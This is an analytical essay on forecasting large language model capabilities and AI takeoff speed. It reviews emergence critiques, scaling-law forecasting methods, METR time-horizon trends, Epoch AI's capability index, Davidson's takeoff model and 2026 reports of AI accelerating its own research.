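*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) compared many different models instead of many copies of one. It used results collected in January 2024 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that runs the same tests on any model submitted to it. The analysis covered 1,186 models with between 10 million and 180 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Sun and colleagues fitted a flexible curve relating each score to model size, allowing for differences between architectures, and found no sudden emergence. Scores generally rose up to about 7 billion parameters and then became harder to predict, and on TruthfulQA the largest models did worse than the smallest.

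Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang extended the analysis in 2025 by adding 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks, and that none of the twelve benchmarks showed the flat stretch followed by a jump that Wei and colleagues had described. On the harder tests, gains became unpredictable at around 84 billion parameters, and three of the scores declined beyond that point.

Continuity proponents can use this to argue that there is no single size at which public models suddenly become capable, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when one developer trains a larger model. If twenty model families each jumped from 25 to 65 percent, but at twenty different sizes, the average across families would rise by two points at each of those sizes and look gradual. The statistical method is also biased toward smooth curves, so it tends to make a sudden jump look gradual. Even with this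 method, the MMLU scores in the 2024 study did not start to rise until about 1.3 billion parameters.

The sample has other weaknesses. More than half the models were versions of Llama, 63 percent had received further training for particular purposes, and few were very large. The study plotted models by number of parameters, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text counted as small even if it had used more compute than a larger one. Sun and colleagues thought that adding a few private models would hardly change the statistics, which is probably true, but the takeoff debate is mostly about those models.

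### GPT-4's coding scores

None of these experiments settles whether researchers could have predicted a score in advance. Researchers can test a curve by fitting it without the largest models' scores, then checking its predictions against them. This is a stronger test than explaining known results, but a weaker one than a forecast recorded before training.

OpenAI came close to that stricter standard when it forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, the coding test, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It recorded the forecast before training finished, using only information available before training began. It also predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute.

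But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published curve is for the third-easiest group. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI could make accurate forecasts where it could measure the success rates of several smaller models. For an ability that small models almost never show, which is the case people worry about, forecasters would have little to extrapolate from.

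The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate, which does not determine the average pass rate itself. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average log pass rate is −0.69. A model that always solves one and solves the other a quarter of the time has the same average log pass rate, but its average pass rate is 62.5 percent instead of 50 percent.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Someone who risks losing $900 for a small chance of winning $10 has made a bad decision even if they win. Earlier models got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from them would have given the wrong prediction. Berti and colleagues complain that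 OpenAI did not disclose its forecasting method. OpenAI did publish the formula, but it kept the models' sizes and training data private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the forecast.

#### Measuring very rare successes

Shengding Hu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, publicly made a similar forecast later in 2023. Their method, PassUntil, measures the performance of weak small models by letting them keep trying until they succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, a normal test will almost always record a failure, but 100,000 attempts will produce about 50 successes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14 percent.

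Using much smaller models, they forecast the coding performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, and reported a deviation of 0.05 percent. They also found cases in which improvement accelerated with scale more than their standard formula allowed, even though they measured success rates this finely. Berti and colleagues note that 2.4 billion parameters is far below the sizes at which most emergent abilities had appeared.

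PassUntil is probably the most convincing support for the critique's claim that scores that look flat often hide measurable progress. It works for programs and sums because a computer can easily check 100,000 answers. Nobody can check 100,000 plans for a biological weapon that way, so the method is least useful for some of the abilities governments most want to forecast.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

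The 2024 follow-up to the metric-artifact critique, by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, looked for the point at which predictability disappears. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each score through the steps by which researchers calculate it:

1. The model gives a log-probability to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
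2. Researchers convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. They divide it by the total probability of the options offered in the question.
4. They mark the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

The first quantity is closely related to training compute. The relationship weakens as the calculation goes on, and it weakens most when the wrong options are included. The invented figures below show how.

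| Model | Right option | Three wrong options | Right option's share | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | Yes |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | 40% | No |

The larger model assigns the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer is lower. But it also assigns much more probability than before to one wrong answer, which becomes its top choice, so its answer is marked wrong.

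The effect of the wrong options may also partly explain why coding was easier to forecast. A coding score depends on whether the program passes its tests, not on how the model ranks three particular wrong programs. There may be other reasons, since Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions.

#### Easy and hard questions

Sudden gains may be hard to forecast partly because benchmark scores average questions that behave differently. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in a benchmark by difficulty. As models grew, they got worse at the hard questions before getting better. On the easy questions they improved, got worse for a while and then improved steadily. If scores on the easy half of a test rise from 50 to 60 percent while scores on the hard half fall from 20 to 10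 percent, the overall score stays at 35 percent. The overall score starts to climb quickly when the temporary decline on the easy questions ends.

Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. They fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the size at which the total score jumps, then combined the curves to predict the total for larger models. Berti and colleagues report that on MMLU, arithmetic and a Persian question-answering test, this method worked better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the total.

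The result shows that a flat score can hide useful information even without a gradual metric. But Wu and Lo developed the method on jumps that had already happened, and they needed existing models' answers to decide which questions were hard. The method would be more persuasive if someone used it to predict a jump that no model had yet made.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a way to forecast sudden gains using small models. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on examples of the task itself. They found that fine-tuning makes the jump in performance occur at a smaller scale, and that more examples move it further. By varying the number of examples, they could fit a curve for how far the jump moves and use it to estimate the scale at which the jump would occur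 without fine-tuning.

For example, a laboratory might find that its models beat chance on a legal test at 8 billion parameters after training on 100 examples, at 4 billion after 1,000 and at 2 billion after 10,000. If it knows how this threshold depends on the number of examples, it can estimate how large a model must be to beat chance with only the few examples in its prompt, without having to train a model that large.

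Snell and colleagues tested the fine-tuning method on benchmarks with known jumps and could forecast across up to a fourfold increase in scale. OpenAI's forecast spanned a thousandfold increase, but Snell and colleagues had the harder problem of predicting when models would start to perform better than chance. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed effective compute to grow fourfold between tests, so a company following that schedule could, at best, use fine-tuning to forecast one test ahead.

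They also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and found that abilities appeared earlier in the version trained on better data. A forecast therefore applies only to models made in much the same way. Berti and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up the normal development of an ability or brings out something the small model could already do.

This approach is better suited than a general scaling law to forecasting a specific danger, because researchers can choose the task. But they need examples of that task, so for an ability such as designing a pathogen, they would be training small models to do what they hope large ones cannot.

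### Forecasting one test from others

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tested whether a new model's score on a difficult task is easier to predict from its scores on simpler tasks than from its size. They used about 100 public models instead of training their own, and found that a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between models' scores on standard benchmarks. Developers differ in how much of these factors they get from a given amount of compute, but a model that scores well on the factors also tends to do well on other tasks. When plotted against these factors, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that the researchers could predict from weaker models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler tests.

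Both camps could cite this result. The smooth curves favour continuity. But if a few factors underlie most abilities, a sudden gain in one factor would raise many abilities together. Ruan and colleagues found no sign of such a gain in the models they studied.

These forecasts covered existing models, with the stronger ones' results held back. To use the method before training, a developer would first have to predict the new model's scores on the simpler tests. Public models also differ in ways that scores don't reveal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showing that training on the tasks in a benchmark can make performance look more predictable. If newer models have had more of this training than older ones, a curve fitted to both will partly measure the effect of that training.

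Chen and colleagues predicted a model's loss from its compute, and then its score from its loss. Berti and colleagues report errors of about 5 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 percent for one with 13 billion. The two-step method was much more accurate than predicting the score directly from compute. It uses Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, and it has the same weakness, since a change in the training text can alter the link between loss and ability.

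### Averages and single abilities

Averages over many tasks can be forecast well more often than scores on individual tasks. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues found that the error rate averaged over a large set of language tasks follows a power law in perplexity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, reanalysed published data on individual tasks and found that scores scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different set of text, could change the trend completely.

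Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 60 tasks are each off by about 8 points, and the errors are unrelated, the forecast for the average will be off by about 1 point. But errors that share a cause won't cancel. A skill that improved 40 of the tasks at once would make the forecast for the average badly wrong too. The good record of forecasts for averages is therefore some evidence that broad jumps have been rare so far. Whether broad jumps happen is more relevant to the takeoff debate than whether three-digit addition improves smoothly.

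The 39 percent figure means that a person who extends the curve of a single ability is more likely than not to be relying on a pattern that isn't there. It doesn't mean that the other 61 percent of tasks jumped, because some scores rose and fell with scale, some were noisy and some hardly changed.

Better experimental control seems to make forecasts more reliable. Krajewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a developer keeps the training recipe fixed, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute, which allows reliable extrapolation. This conflicts with Lourie's result less than it first appears to, because a company planning its next model can hold its methods constant or nearly constant, while a regulator comparing models from ten companies cannot. The company will usually have the better forecast, and it also has more reason to keep that forecast private.

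The choice of test cases can matter as much as the formula. Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on past BIG-Bench results and used it to predict missing scores. Berti and colleagues say that the network explained over 95 percent of the variation when the missing scores were scattered at random. With that split, the training data often included the same model's scores on similar tasks, or a slightly smaller model's score on the same task. The network did worse on combinations of model families and tasks that were not in its training data, and emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, though not impossible.

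In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by researchers including a group at New York University, reported a similar but more accurate method. The researchers trained a neural network on the histories of public models to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. They avoided assuming any particular formula because some scores rise steadily, others level off and others get worse. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

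This is impressive accuracy, but the method needs earlier scores to extrapolate from, so it is more useful for following a model during training than for deciding whether to train it. The average error can also be 2 points when a few of the errors are large. Errors of half a point on 63 tasks and 33 points on the other three would average just under 2, and those three might be the tasks where scores jumped. A developer worried about one dangerous ability would want to know the largest errors and which tasks they occurred on, as well as the mean.

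Researchers who propose new forecasting methods do not describe the problem as solved. In February 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* still called scaling laws for task scores "substantially noisier and less reliable" than those for loss. It mentions one response, by Xu and colleagues, who sort tasks into groups and make forecasts for the predictable groups. That is a sensible way to plan a training run, but it is less help to someone who needs a forecast for a task in another group.

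## From growth in scale to speed in time

Neither the 2022 findings nor the metric-artifact critique measured takeoff, because both plotted scores against parameters or training compute rather than time. A developer who could forecast every score of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would still not know when anyone will train it or how it will change the world, and takeoff concerns both. OpenAI introduced all eight sizes of GPT-3 in a single 2020 paper, so its jump in arithmetic lies between models that came out on the same day. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the vertical axis of such plots but kept the horizontal axis. Neither the findings nor the critique covered effects outside the tests, such as the growth in world output that Christiano had forecast.

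### How long a thirteenfold increase takes

Scale can be converted into time if the growth rate of training runs is known. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from 8 to 80 percent, took about 13.5 times as much training compute. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, an R-fold increase takes

years = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020 (*Trends in AI*, 2026). With R = 13.5, that gives about 1.6 years.

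Better methods shorten the time needed by raising effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate covers pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text.

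| Assumed progress in methods | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 13.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 1.6 years |
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 9-fold | 1.2 years |
| Compute needed halves every 8 months | 14-fold | 1 year |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 26-fold | 0.8 years |

The rate of progress in methods is the least certain number here. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. That is close to the 2.8-fold gain implied by an 8-month halving time, but it comes from the prices of running open models, so it concerns the cost of answering questions rather than of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure for how quickly developers can match an existing ability. At that rate, a company with a fixed computing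 budget could make up a 13.5-fold disadvantage in under eight months, compared with 30 months at Epoch AI's rate. The 60-fold figure doesn't belong in the table, because it depends partly on subjective weights and because copying an ability is usually easier than reaching it first, but it does matter for how quickly a dangerous ability would spread.

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year either. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and methods did not improve, the same increase would take 2.8 years.

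A rise that looks almost vertical on the plot corresponds to roughly a year of progress at the frontier. That is enough time for developers to train and test a model partway up the curve, but it gives a legislature little time to respond. Users may still see a single jump in ability because developers release models at intervals.

### Davidson's model of a fast but continuous takeoff

The calculation assumes a constant growth rate. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, the rate itself will rise. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled this in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In outline, the model works as follows:

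1. Effective compute grows as companies spend more on training and as chips and software improve.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the cognitive tasks in the economy, including those in AI research.
3. The automated tasks speed up research on chips and software, and the prospect of profit attracts more investment.
4. Effective compute therefore grows faster, and the cycle repeats.

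Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them. His central guess was that getting from the first point to the second would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. Although his model has no sudden jumps, he gave roughly even odds that the takeoff would last less than three years, and about a one in four chance that it would last less than one.

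A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year throughout, and every 8 months, without AI's help, better methods halve the compute needed for the same performance. In the last column, AI speeds up progress in methods by an invented factor that doubles at each stage.

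| Share of tasks AI can do | Time without AI's help | Assumed speed-up in methods | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40% | 10.4 months | 2 times | 7.5 months |
| 40 to 60% | 10.4 months | 4 times | 4.8 months |
| 60 to 80% | 10.4 months | 8 times | 2.8 months |
| 80 to 100% | 10.4 months | 16 times | 1.5 months |
| Whole takeoff | 3.5 years | | 1.4 years |

A plot of AI's share of tasks against effective compute would be the same straight line with or without AI's help, but with that help the second half of the takeoff lasts about four months. Each system still has a slightly weaker predecessor, as continuity proponents expect, but the last few predecessors might be only weeks old. Researchers who found a fault in one of them would have little time to fix it before the next arrived.

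Whether the speed-up would keep growing depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of research it can do is proportional to the efficiency of its software. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19 percent longer, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. The threshold at r = 1 is the same kind as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, although just above it the acceleration is mild. At r = 1.25, efficiency would take almost six times as long to rise a thousandfold as it took to double the first time.

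Nobody knows r well. In a November 2025 newsletter summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they called for experiments. The economist Phil Trammell raised a separate problem in July 2026. A company might have millions of automated researchers and still be unable to divide up their work and combine the results efficiently. Trammell thinks this could delay an explosive acceleration even after AI can do all the research. This is plausible, since a project in which every experiment depends on the last one gains little from adding researchers. But it wouldn't stop each AI researcher from working faster.

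### METR's task-length trend

By late 2026, several groups were plotting AI capability against dates. The best-known plot comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the human.

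Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR runs a model six times on each one and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours will succeed 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks.

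METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the second by nearly 7. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity by a fixed date.

This is better evidence for continuity proponents than anything in the critique, because it tracks progress over time and uses tasks closer to real work than arithmetic is. But it averages across tasks, and sudden gains on separate tasks can easily add up to a smooth trend in the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

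The choice of metric also affects the shape of this curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equal increases in difficulty for AI. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate could pass through the first range so quickly that it looked like a breakthrough.

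The growth rate otherwise seems fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could all be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster, and this would bias the growth rate itself.

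#### Longer tasks and messier work

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

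The gap may be larger in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared METR-style time horizon estimates with data OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizon for the best model on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. The companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam matched the models, the gap shrank, but the estimates were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

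Naam concludes that the popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of a researcher's job, which METR warns against. How much the forecasts overstate is less certain, because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. If β is 1 and 15 percent of real requests are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, the 80 percent horizon falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. If 19 percent are impossible, it falls to a twentieth.

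Both camps can find support in models that do well on checkable tasks and poorly on open-ended ones. Continuity proponents can say that performance on real work is lagging behind the benchmarks, which leaves more time to prepare. Discontinuity proponents can say that this gap is what a capability overhang would look like. If poor judgement is the one thing holding back many kinds of work, a model that acquired good judgement could improve at all of them together. METR's trend can't show which camp is right, since horizons on well-specified tasks might rise at the usual rate in both cases.

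### A bend in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so a broad jump should be easier to see there than in a coding test. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

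A projection of 6 points a year from that date would have been about 16 points too low by September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166. That is a large error, since only 4 points separated first place from third. Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models.

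The index's trend changes slope but shows no sudden jump. A forecaster relying on the old trend would have been wrong about the next two years, but could have noticed the error within months and corrected it. In the terms of the 2021 debate, reasoning models were an innovation that arrived in an already large industry. Their effects were broader than those of most jumps catalogued in 2022 and built up over two years. This supports the continuity proponents' claim that people can follow progress, but it counts against assuming that the rate of progress will stay the same.

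Even a broad index doesn't show differences between fields. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of ECI but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An ECI point also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real-world impact. The same years of progress look linear in ECI points and exponential in hours of human work, so neither curve alone shows whether the effects on society are speeding up.

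### How much AI speeds up its own development

In Davidson's feedback loop, progress accelerates because AI does the research. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If effective compute grew at twice the usual exponential rate, the 13.5-fold increase behind GPT-3's arithmetic would take six months instead of a year.

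Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew out what a doubling would imply. Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate, now works at METR but was not involved in this assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

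1. Compute is growing at its own pace, so progress in methods must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. She puts the factor at 2 to 3.
2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She guesses it is now about 10.

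She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The required gain in labour productivity depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. With Epoch AI's growth rates, doubling the rate of overall progress requires methods to improve about 3.5 times as fast and labour to become more than 12 times as productive. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, labour must become about 4 times as productive. The extrapolation also depends on r staying high enough and coordination not becoming the bottleneck.

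In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited AI with speeding up its own development. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug newer AI systems, which is a much weaker claim than AI doing the research alone.

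The News International also links self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule, but more frequent releases can divide the same annual progress into smaller steps. AI could contribute a great deal without accelerating progress because, as Cotra points out, ideas get harder to find and researchers need more help to keep up the same pace. Calling AI a major factor therefore doesn't show that progress has accelerated as Davidson's model predicts. To find out how much AI contributes, Google would have to measure how much its research slows when some teams work without AI.
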